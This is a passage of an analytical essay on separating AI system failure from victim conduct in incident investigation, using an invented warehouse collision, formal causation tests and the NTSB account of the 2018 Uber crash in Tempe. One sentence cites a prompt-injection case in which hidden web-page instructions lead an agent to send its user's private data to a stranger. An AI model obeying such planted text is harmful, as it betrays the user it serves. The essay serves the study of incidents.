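# Separating system failure from victim conduct in AI incident analysis

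## What an investigation has to keep apart

AI incident analysis studies how AI systems come to be involved in harm to people, property or the environment. It borrows many of its methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and it shares a difficult kind of case with them, in which the system failed and the person who was hurt had also made a mistake. The investigator then has to work out what each contributed, and whether the system would have failed without the mistake. Asking whose fault it was is a poor way to start, because it combines several questions that have different answers.

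### An invented collision

In a hypothetical warehouse, the company uses driverless pallet carriers in the same aisles where staff pick orders. Each carrier has a forward camera and a detector, which is software that marks the people in each image. When the detector marks someone in or near the carrier's path, the carrier slows or stops. A yellow line on the floor divides the vehicle lane from the walkway, and a site rule requires staff to keep to the walkway.

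The detector works well on people whose arms are free, but it misses about three in ten people carrying a large carton, because the carton hides most of the body. A worker carrying one finds pallets blocking the walkway and steps over the line to get around them. The detector misses her, the carrier doesn't brake, and the collision breaks her leg.

The set-up is close to real practice. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes mobile robots that share warehouse aisles with people and have to slow down, stop or take a wide detour whenever someone enters their path. It also presents a system that detects people with a single colour camera.

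Four questions need separate answers:

1. Did the carrier fall short of what it should do?
2. Would the collision have happened if the worker had stayed behind the line?
3. Would the detector have missed her anyway?
4. Who should take the blame, or pay?

Whether the carrier fell short depends on a standard, and the obvious standard, the specification, may itself be at fault. Suppose the purchase contract only asked for a detector that finds people with their arms free. Then the detector met its specification and still missed her, so knowing that it worked as designed doesn't settle much. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for automated vehicle functions that work as designed but are still dangerous, allows for faulty specifications. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains that the ISO standard recognises two kinds of shortfall: a component may perform too poorly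 (a detector that finds too few obstacles), or someone may have specified it badly (a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive).

A single error is also weak evidence. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that if a detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame, the vehicle may lose a moment of braking and make up for it by braking harder. It can't do that if the miss persists through the whole approach, so an investigator needs the log of the carrier's full approach.

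If the worker had stayed behind the line, the carrier would have rolled past her. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if one factor had been different and the rest had stayed the same. It establishes outcome dependence, meaning that the harm would have been different if the victim had acted differently. But it is a fact about the worker's position, and an investigator can learn nothing about the detector from it.

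The carton she was carrying is the relevant fact for the detector. Suppose the company reruns the trip with volunteers carrying cartons, some on the walkway and some in the lane. If the detector misses three in ten in both places, her step into the lane made no difference to the miss, because the detector would have been just as likely to miss her on the walkway, where nobody would have noticed. If it misses one in ten on the walkway and three in ten in the lane, perhaps because a person coming round a stack of pallets appears late and close, there is some failure dependence, meaning that the system would have been less likely to fail if the victim had acted differently.

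If an investigator defines the failure as "the carrier did not brake for a person in its lane", the failure depends by definition on a person being in the lane, and the two kinds of dependence can no longer be distinguished. To keep them apart, the investigator has to describe what went wrong in the component itself, as in "the detector did not mark a person who was in view".

Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort circumstances by whether they change the input to the system and, separately, whether they change the chance that bad behaviour by the vehicle ends in harm. An obstacle's colour can change the camera image but has no effect on whether failing to brake causes a crash. Road grip affects the chance of a crash without changing the image. The presence of the obstacle does both, and so does the worker's step over the line, which makes her two contributions easy to confuse. Czarnecki and Kuwajima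 also caution that a circumstance can change the input without being responsible for the error, so the fact that her step changed the picture doesn't show that it caused the miss.

Some newer designs make system failure and victim conduct harder to separate. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* describes a system that estimates from head direction whether a person is aware of the robot, and it cites earlier work which found that robots using such information can safely pass closer to people. If the carrier worked this way, the worker's attention would be one of its inputs. A worker who faced the carrier while thinking about something else might be classified as aware of it, and the carrier might give her less room. Her inattention would then matter both because she failed to get out of the way and because the software wrongly classified her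 as aware.

### Cause, blame and liability

The question of who should take the blame or pay differs in kind from the other three, and it combines separate questions of blame and liability. A cause is a factor that affected whether or how the harm happened. Blame is a judgement that someone behaved worse than they should have and deserves criticism for it. Liability is a legal duty to answer for the harm, usually by paying compensation, under rules that vary from place to place.

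The worker's step was a cause of her injury in the ordinary sense that the injury would not have happened without it. Whether she deserves blame is much less clear, because someone had blocked the walkway with pallets. The term "victim conduct" is useful because it leaves the question of blame open. It covers whatever the harmed person did or failed to do before the harm, whether or not it broke a rule.

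The same restraint applies to the AI system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, includes a case only if an AI system was "implicated" in it. In practice, its editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that an implicated system is not necessarily solely responsible, and that the finding does not mean its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect. The editors' test removes the system from the scenario but leaves the victim's behaviour unchanged. The warehouse collision would easily meet the test for inclusion, but that would not show how much the step over the line contributed.

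### The weakness and the occasion

A failure mode is a system's standing tendency to go wrong in a certain kind of situation. Software that learned its task from examples usually goes wrong at some rate, such as three times in ten, rather than every time the situation arises. A failure event is one occasion when the system goes wrong in that way. The detector's trouble with cartons is a failure mode, and it was already present when the company switched the carriers on. What happened to the worker that afternoon was a failure event.

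Engineers don't use these words consistently, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes. It adopts the definitions in one software engineering standard, where a failure mode is the way a failure shows itself. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) follows the reliability researcher Rausand in defining a failure as an event, a fault as the state of being unable to do the job, and a failure mode as the way a fault shows itself. Readers of investigation reports therefore have to check which sense the writer means. The part of Rausand's scheme that carries over to AI incidents is the distinction between a lasting state and an event that happens at a particular time.

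Because of that split, "the victim triggered it" and "the victim caused the weakness" are different claims. In ISO 21448, a weakness lies dormant until a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the situation, activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose cruise control relies on a radar with a field of view too narrow for bends. Nothing goes wrong until there is a slower car ahead in the same lane on a bend, which the radar then detects late. The slower car triggered the late detection but did not cause the radar's narrow field of view.

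People are harder to reason about than slow cars because people can break rules, and a broken rule looks like an explanation. When a detector misses an object, the triggering condition, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, includes the object itself and anything else that made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. A person the detector misses is therefore always part of the trigger, whether they were trespassing or standing exactly where the rules told them to stand. Saying that a victim triggered the failure does not show that they did anything wrong.

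Saying that the worker caused the weakness is a serious claim, and it needs different evidence from the claim that she triggered it. She would have caused a weakness if, for example, she had knocked the carrier's camera out of line with a trolley the week before and told no one. To establish that, an investigator would examine the machine's history, including its training data, installation and repairs. The claim that she triggered the weakness needs only the log of that afternoon. In the original case, the machine's history suggests that she did not cause the weakness, since the detector would still miss three in ten people with cartons if she were not in the building.

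Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, make a similar distinction for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. "System factors" are choices in training and design that make an agent prone to a class of incidents, and "contextual factors" are the conditions that trigger a particular one. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger, the weak filtering of inputs is a system factor and the malicious page is a contextual one. They acknowledge that the distinction can blur, and advise analysts to classify a borderline factor in whichever way best helps them find a fix. That advice is sensible for preventing the next incident, but less useful for deciding what came from the system and what from the victim, because the easiest thing to fix may not be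 what went wrong.

Investigators also risk arguing in a circle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds this problem in ISO 21448, which explains hazardous behaviour by weaknesses and triggering conditions, then defines both by reference to hazardous behaviour. An investigator does much the same by saying that the carrier hit the worker because of a weakness in its detector, then offering the collision as the only evidence of that weakness. An investigator can avoid this by describing the failure mode without mentioning the accident. For example, the company can test the claim that the detector misses three in ten people who carry large cartons, using volunteers and a carrier moving at walking pace.

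### Who was who

The victim is the person who suffered the harm. The operator is the person supposed to supervise or control the system, such as a shift supervisor who watches the carriers on a screen and can stop them. A user uses the system for their own purpose, such as a picker who calls a carrier to a shelf. A bystander is nearby but neither supervises nor uses the system. The developer built or supplied the system, and the deployer chose it and put it into use. In the warehouse, the developer is the carrier's manufacturer and the deployer is the warehouse company.

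Official documents use some of these words differently. In the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, an operator is the entity that runs an automated vehicle on public roads, typically a company. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, "operator" covers providers, manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors. Definitions of "deployer" differ too. Atherton and McGregor list users among the possible deployers, so someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home is a deployer in the database. The Act does not count that person as a deployer because it excludes people who use an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity.

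One person can hold several roles. If the injured worker had called the carrier herself, she would be both user and victim. A shift supervisor hit by a carrier on the warehouse floor is both operator and victim. The hardest case is a driver who dies while supervising a car that is steering itself. The driver's inattention is both victim conduct and the failure of a safeguard that the design relied on. An investigator has to examine it as both, because whether the driver took reasonable care for their own safety is a separate question from whether it was reasonable to build a system that depended on their constant attention.

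A car's level of automation determines how much attention its design requires from the driver. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that regulators cite, defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the human driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, no one has to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits. NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if it is meant to become one, even with a safety operator on board, so a test car with a human supervisor is not necessarily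 a Level 2 car.

The levels apply to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at different levels on a single trip. They describe what the design expects of the person, regardless of what the person does. In SAE International's example, someone who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, states the same rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

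An investigator can use this to determine whose job it was to watch, but not whether a person could realistically have kept watching for hours when the system hardly ever needed help, or whether watching would have prevented the crash.

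## Tests for whether a factor caused the harm

The usual way to decide whether a factor caused a harm is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, a driver's failure to watch the road is a cause of a crash if watching the road would have prevented it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes the test as perhaps the most widely used causal test in tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs.

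Several factors can pass the but-for test for the same harm. A model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, tells jurors in discrimination cases to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. In its example, the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn, and each error is a but-for cause of the collision. Likewise, the worker's step and the detector's miss were both necessary for the warehouse collision, so both were causes, and the test does not rank them.

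The but-for test fails when either error alone would have been enough to cause the injury. Suppose the worker steps out from behind a stack of pallets when the carrier is a metre away, too close for it to stop, and the detector also misses her. If she had stepped out earlier, the carrier would still have hit her because the detector missed her. It would also have hit her if the detector had marked her, because it had no room to brake. Under the test, neither error counts as a cause of the injury.

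In the standard legal example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts uniformly refuse to conclude that neither fire was a cause. But when two people each neglect a duty to prevent a harm, and either one's neglect would have been enough, courts mostly hold neither liable. A detector that fails to mark someone looks more like a neglected duty than like a fire, so concluding that neither factor caused the harm may be less absurd for AI incidents than the fire example suggests.

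The test also struggles when one error causes the harm before another can. Suppose a second carrier is coming the other way, its detector has also missed the worker, and it would have hit her a second later. She would then have broken her leg even without the first carrier's error, so the test does not count that error as a cause, although the first carrier plainly broke her leg.

### Repairs for redundant causes

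The legal scholars Hart and Honoré first described the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and Wright later developed it in detail. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. For the worker who steps out a metre ahead of the carrier, one such set is her late step and the carrier's motion. Another is her presence in the lane, the carrier's motion and the detector's miss. Her late step and the detector's miss are each necessary to one of these sets, so both are causes.

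Halpern objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. In an example he takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that the sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern doesn't see how this condition makes the set any more sufficient, because someone who has drunk the poison is either alive when it takes effect, and dies of it, or is already dead.

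Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl tried to remove this looseness with *structural equations*, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. Diagrams of such models show an arrow running from each variable to those that depend on it. The warehouse needs three variables:

- V (victim conduct) is 1 if the worker steps over the line and 0 if she stays behind it.
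- F (system failure) is 1 if the detector misses her and 0 if it marks her.
- H (harm) is 1 if the carrier hits her and 0 if it doesn't.

When both errors are necessary for the harm, H = min(V, F), which equals 1 only if V and F are both 1.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version of the definition. An investigator who wants to know whether V = 1 caused H = 1 goes through three steps:

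1. Check that both happened. The worker stepped over the line and the carrier hit her.
2. Change V to 0 and see whether the harm disappears, with the option of freezing other variables at the values they actually had. With F frozen at 1, H = min(0, 1) = 0, so the harm disappears.
3. Check that the proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. "She stepped over the line and sneezed" fails, because the step alone makes the difference.

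The detector's miss passes by the same steps, so the definition agrees with the but-for test here.

When either error is enough for the harm, let V = 1 stand for the late step, so that H = max(V, F). Changing only V or only F to 0 leaves H at 1, while changing both brings H to 0. Under the newer version, the pair of errors is therefore the cause, and each error is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions were more permissive. They let the investigator suppose that the detector had marked her, and then ask whether the harm would have depended on her late step. It would have, so each error counts as a cause in its own right. Halpern sees merit in both results. The newer version seems more useful for incident work because it gives different answers when both errors were necessary and when either was enough.

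Freezing variables also handles the case of the second carrier if the model has a variable for whether that carrier reaches her. The second carrier did not reach her, so the investigator freezes that variable at 0 and removes the first carrier's error. The injury then disappears, so the first carrier's error is a cause. No similar step shows that the second carrier's error is a cause.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) apply a version of the definition to incidents involving AI agents and robots. They prove that it agrees with the NESS test whenever adding a factor can never prevent the harm, which is true of all their incident scenarios. For such incidents, an investigator can use whichever test is easier to explain.

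### Two measures of dependence

All of these tests treat the harm as the effect, as outcome dependence does. Failure dependence treats the system's failure as the effect instead. Each can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

Outcome dependence = P(H | do(V=1)) − P(H | do(V=0))

Failure dependence = P(F | do(V=1)) − P(F | do(V=0))

Here P(H | do(V=1)) is the probability of harm if someone sets V to 1 from outside. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) describe this operation as replacing the variable's usual equation with a constant and solving the remaining equations.

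Setting V is different from selecting trips where workers happened to cross the line. Suppose people with large cartons can't squeeze past the pallets and so cross the line more often than others. The carriers' logs would then show more misses beyond the line simply because more people there carry large cartons. So if the company reruns the trip with volunteers, it has to assign each one to a side by coin toss.

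The table gives results for two imaginary detectors, with rounder miss rates than before. It assumes that a carrier hits everyone in its lane whom the detector misses, and nobody behind the line.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate beyond the line | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Miss rate behind the line | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Failure dependence | 0 | 0.19 |
| Outcome dependence | 0.20 | 0.20 |

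With detector A, failure dependence is zero, even though the harm would not have happened without both errors. Detector B misses 20% of people beyond the line and 1% of those behind it, so its failure dependence is 0.19. Outcome dependence is the same for both detectors.

Both measures describe the average risk over many trips like hers, not what happened that afternoon. Outcome dependence is only 0.20, but given that the carrier did hit her, staying behind the line would certainly have saved her. A high failure dependence also isn't necessarily to the system's credit, since Detector B works almost perfectly where a miss would hurt nobody.

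### The same-inputs check

With detector B, the worker's position affected the failure, but that doesn't show that her rule-breaking did. To separate the two, an investigator can replace her conduct with blameless conduct that gives the system the same inputs. Suppose a supervisor had sent her over the line at the same moment with the same carton. The camera would have recorded the same picture, and the detector would have been just as likely to miss her. Her breach of the site rule therefore contributed nothing to the miss with either detector. For a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, as in the fatal 2018 automated-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, the stand-in might be a road worker in the same place.

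The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree fell there. Under the but-for test, the driving was a cause of the accident, because without it the train would have been somewhere else. The "aspect cause" version of the test considers only what was wrong with the driving, which was exceeding the speed limit. The train would also have avoided the tree at other speeds, including faster ones, so the speeding as such was arguably not necessary for the accident. Courts apply this version only occasionally, and inconsistently.

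For software, the investigator can run the check as an experiment by replaying the recorded inputs and observing what the system does. Du and Chen include such replays in their audit method. They say an exact replay requires the same model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), a repeatable way of running the model, and a controlled environment. If a company hosts the model and its answers vary from run to run, repeated replays give only a failure rate with a margin of error.

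The stand-in has to match the victim in everything the system can sense. A worker following orders may walk more steadily than one taking a shortcut, and the difference could affect software that predicts where people will go. Some misconduct, such as sticking tape over the camera, has no obvious blameless equivalent, although a label that fell off a carton might produce the same blank image. A system that fails the check isn't necessarily defective, because the check shows that the wrongfulness of the conduct didn't produce the failure but leaves open whether the designers should have prepared for a person in that place.

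### Why these numbers are not shares of fault

Jurors who divide fault usually have to state percentages that add up to 100. Two well-known measures look as if they might supply them.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing that factor alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

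In the warehouse, when both errors were necessary, the worker's step and the detector's miss each get a degree of 1, for a total of 2. When either error would have been enough, each gets 1/2, only because there was a backup cause. Du and Chen say that these degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. The worker's degree is the same whether she was taking a shortcut or following orders, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the person.

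Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible. If a worker believed that carriers miss one person in a thousand when she stepped out, her degree of blame for the collision would be 0.001. Using the tested miss rate of one in five, it would be 0.20. They add that in a legal setting the relevant beliefs may be those the person should have had. This is closer to what a jury weighs, but it still gives no way to divide a total between the worker and the manufacturer.

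Pearl's *probability of necessity* is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. For the detector, it is the probability that a miss that occurred with the worker over the line would not have occurred if the worker had stayed behind it. Tian and Pearl show that test data determine this probability only under two assumptions. *Exogeneity* means that nothing influences both the worker's position and whether the detector misses. *Monotonicity* means that stepping over the line never turns a miss into a detection. If both hold, the probability of necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the miss rate behind the line to the miss rate over it. For detector B that is 1 − 0.01/0.20 = 0.95. If only exogeneity holds, it is at least 0.95.

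For Detector A, the answer is 0 with monotonicity, as the equal miss rates suggest, but could be anything from 0 to 1 without it. The detector might miss people in dark jackets in the dim lane and people in pale jackets against the pale wall of the walkway. If each group is a fifth of the staff, the miss rates are equal, yet the detector would have marked every person it misses in the lane if they had been on the walkway. Failure dependence of zero therefore shows that the worker's step made no difference to the miss rate on average. Only a rerun of her own case, with the same jacket, can show that it made no difference to the detector's failure that afternoon.

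Even a rerun may not settle the matter if the detector's misses are truly random. Watson and Beckers (2026) derive a different formula for that situation in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. If no hidden factor is at work, the probability of necessity is the chance of no failure under the alternative. For detector A this is 0.80, because a second attempt would succeed four times in five. Moving her to another spot in the lane with the same miss rate would also give 0.80, so the figure measures the value of a second attempt and has nothing to do with the line. An investigator who reports the 0.80 without the zero difference in miss rates will mislead people.

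These probabilities are not shares either, since in the collision the probability of necessity is 1 for both the worker's step and the detector's miss. Tian and Pearl note that, assuming exogeneity, a factor that more than doubles a risk is "more probable than not" a necessary cause. They add that courts have often used a doubled risk as the threshold for deciding whether someone is legally responsible.

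The Shapley value, from game theory, divides responsibility into shares by averaging what each party adds to the outcome over every order in which the parties could join. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to two automated vehicles that meet at a snowy junction and don't brake. If they had braked, one would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the other a 60% chance. The vehicle with the better chance of stopping gets a share of 0.64, and the other gets 0.24. The shares total 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

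In the warehouse, where both errors were necessary for the harm, the same method gives half to the worker and half to the detector regardless of why she was in the lane, though a jury would care about her reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the strength of the causal connection as only one factor in apportioning liability, alongside degrees of fault. The model can't be used to calculate fault because none of its variables, V, F and H, represents it.

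### Disputes over the model

One objection to these methods is that their answer depends on the variables the investigator chooses. Halpern discusses a railway engineer who flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. In a model with one variable for which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause of the arrival. If each track has its own variable, the investigator can hold "took the left track" at its actual value, "no", while undoing the flip. The train then takes neither track and does not arrive, so the flip counts as a cause.

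Halpern handles this example by disregarding possibilities that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train that vanishes at the switch. More generally, he replies that no model is uniquely right. In his 2014 paper he counts this as an advantage, since people who disagree about causes are often really disagreeing about the model, and writing the model down shows them where they differ. This is fair, but it gives the investigator a lot of power. Only variables that the model is built to explain can be causes, and everything else is background. An investigator who treats the pallets on the walkway as background has ruled out the blocked walkway as a cause before running any test.

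The analyst also has to choose an alternative to the victim's conduct. If the worker had not stepped over the line, she might have waited for someone to move the pallets, taken another aisle, or put the carton down and walked through the lane with her arms free. If the detector misses only one in a hundred people whose arms are free, choosing the last alternative raises failure dependence for detector A from 0 to 0.19, even though the detector is the same.

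People tend to pick the alternative that seems normal, and what seems normal depends partly on what they think someone ought to have done. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that two people can agree on the whole causal structure and still disagree about the cause because they differ on what is normal. Halpern worries that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. He answers that the law limits this choice by supplying standards, such as the required strength of a seat belt or the conduct of a reasonable person. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds experimental support for Hart and Honoré's view that people pick out abnormal events and free choices as causes.

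Evidence about how people choose does not show that they choose well, and using a standard of proper conduct brings blame back into what should be a finding about cause. It is safer to name the realistic alternatives before testing and report the result for each.

The hardest objection is that the system's design may have encouraged the worker's conduct. The model so far has treated her step as her own doing. But staff who have watched carriers stop for people daily for months may come to assume the lane is safe, much as drivers stop watching the road when a car steers itself well (automation complacency). In that case, an arrow runs from the system to V. Setting V with "do" deletes that arrow, which removes the design's influence on the worker from the calculation.

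The remedy is to add a variable for the design and test it too. Suppose that when pallets block the walkway, 30 in 100 workers step over the line around carriers that inspire this trust, and 10 in 100 around carriers that don't. With detector A's miss rate of one in five, the risk of a collision is 0.06 around the first kind of carrier and 0.02 around the second. The design adds 0.04 to the risk even though the detector works equally well in both cases. The worker's step is still a but-for cause, and failure dependence is still zero. To estimate the design's effect, an investigator would need evidence about behaviour, such as whether people crossed the line more often after the carriers arrived.

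The law has a comparable rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act can break the causal chain between a defendant's act and the harm only if the defendant did not supply the motive for that later act. The later act usually must also be intentional or reckless, so a careless step into the lane would not be enough.

Including an arrow from the system to the victim can also give a safety feature too much credit. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The drinker survives. Every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because with the poison held fixed, the drinker would have died without the antidote. Most people would disagree, because there would have been no poison without the antidote. A carrier's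 automatic brake would get the same undeserved credit each time a worker entered the lane because they were relying on the brake, and the carrier stopped.

Du and Chen describe the extreme case, in which someone rigs one software agent to issue a harmful command if and only if a message from an innocent agent is present. The innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm. Under their method, an agent is therefore culpable only if it also breached a duty of its own, which no causal test can establish.

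## Which failures depended on the pedestrian: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which was still in development. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to supervise it, was streaming a television show on her phone. The pedestrian was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk and had methamphetamine in her blood.

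The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the pedestrian's crossing as one of several contributing factors. That ranking doesn't show which failures would have happened whatever the pedestrian did. The most useful part of the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) for identifying those failures is a table of what the car recorded.

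### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software gave each object it detected a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" for something unknown) and a predicted path. This is how it handled the pedestrian, using radar at first and then lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
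| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around it |
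| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

In Tempe, the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her when she was about 350 feet away, but for more than five seconds the software kept misclassifying her and predicting her path incorrectly.

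An investigator can pick out seven separate failures:

1. The software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks.
2. It could not settle on a label for a person pushing a bicycle.
3. It discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed.
4. It held back braking for one second after recognising an emergency.
5. It would not brake hard merely to soften a crash.
6. Uber had set up the car so that Volvo's own emergency braking was off.
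7. The operator was looking down.

We can test whether each failure in Tempe depended on the pedestrian's conduct by asking whether it would still have happened if she had crossed at the same pace, with the same bicycle, but in a crosswalk.

### Labels, goals and the crosswalk

Uber's software predicted paths partly from the goals it assigned to road users. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a travel lane would continue along that lane, and it could predict the same for a bicycle. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Of the seven failures, this is the only one that clearly depended on where the pedestrian crossed, because the rule refers to crosswalks.

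Even so, the rule may have made no difference that night. According to the NTSB, the software could still predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed movement, provided it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian. It never labelled this woman as a pedestrian. If she had been in a crosswalk and the software had still labelled her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, a rule about pedestrians' goals would not have applied to her. So where she crossed affected the prediction only if it also affected her label, or if the software gave crossing goals to bicycles at crosswalks, which the NTSB does not mention.

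The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash gives two answers to whether crossing outside a crosswalk affected how the system labeled the pedestrian. In the factual section, the investigators attribute both the wrong label and the wrong predicted path to her crossing "at a location without a crosswalk". In the analysis, they write that the system could detect and identify pedestrians in general, and they attribute the wrong label to the difficulty of identifying objects, which they call a challenge for any automated driving system. They give three separate reasons for the wrong path: the system could not identify her as a pedestrian, it ignored the tracking history of objects whose label had changed, and it could not assign a goal of jaywalking.

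These accounts differ on how much of the failure depended on where the victim chose to cross. The factual section's wording implies that her choice caused both the wrong label and the missing goal, and that nearly everything the software did afterward depended on it. In the analysis, it explains only the missing goal.

The analysis is probably right. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier technical document from the same investigation, has a fuller version of the disputed sentence, in which the missing crosswalk also explains why the system failed to predict "her goal as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist". It seems that the crosswalk explanation was meant for goals and a drafter applied it to the label as well. Both documents describe labelling as combining data from the lidar, radar and cameras, and neither mentions the stored map in doing so. Uber later made the software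 allow for jaywalking by changing path prediction. Location may still have influenced the label, since neither document lists everything the labelling software took into account.

The bicycle is another possible reason for the changing labels. A person walking beside a bicycle has the outline of neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist, and that outline would have looked much the same in a crosswalk. But the NTSB doesn't say that the bicycle caused the labels to change, and no test separated its effect from those of the pedestrian's dark coat or the poor light.

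The loss of tracking history did not depend on her location either, except through its effect on the label. Whenever an object's label changed, the software treated the object as new, so someone who had been walking steadily across the road for seconds appeared to have just arrived. The table shows "stationary" again at almost every label change. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated from them that she was moving towards the car's lane, whatever label it gave her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

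Her drug use could affect the software only by changing her path and timing. The NTSB considered the methamphetamine level high enough to indicate impairment, and concluded that her unsafe crossing was "possibly" due to it. The investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. Whatever the reason, the sensors recorded an object's position and speed. If a sober road worker following instructions had pushed the same bicycle along the same path at the same time, the car would have received the same inputs and made the same errors. By the same-inputs check, neither her impairment nor her breach of Arizona's crossing law contributed to the software's failure.

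Both may have contributed a great deal to her death. She could have seen the car's headlights from where she was when its radar first detected her, and the car would have passed if she had waited a few seconds on the median. Outcome dependence is as strong here as it was for the warehouse worker who stepped over the line. The choice of alternative is slightly complicated because the median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, along with signs telling people not to cross. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

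### Two braking rules and a calculation

When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, two of Uber's rules kept it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The first rule delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard, which also gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Under the second rule, if the danger remained after the delay, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the crash without exceeding either limit. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

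Neither rule was specific to crosswalks or pedestrians. Both would have applied equally to a lorry that stopped suddenly or a child who ran out from behind a parked van. The pedestrian's conduct affected them only through the late recognition, which resulted from the labels and paths.

How much did the lost second cost? The speeds in the log put the car about 22.3 metres from her when the emergency began, travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second (m/s). Suppose it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from that instant. The square of its speed on reaching her would have been:

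19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 60

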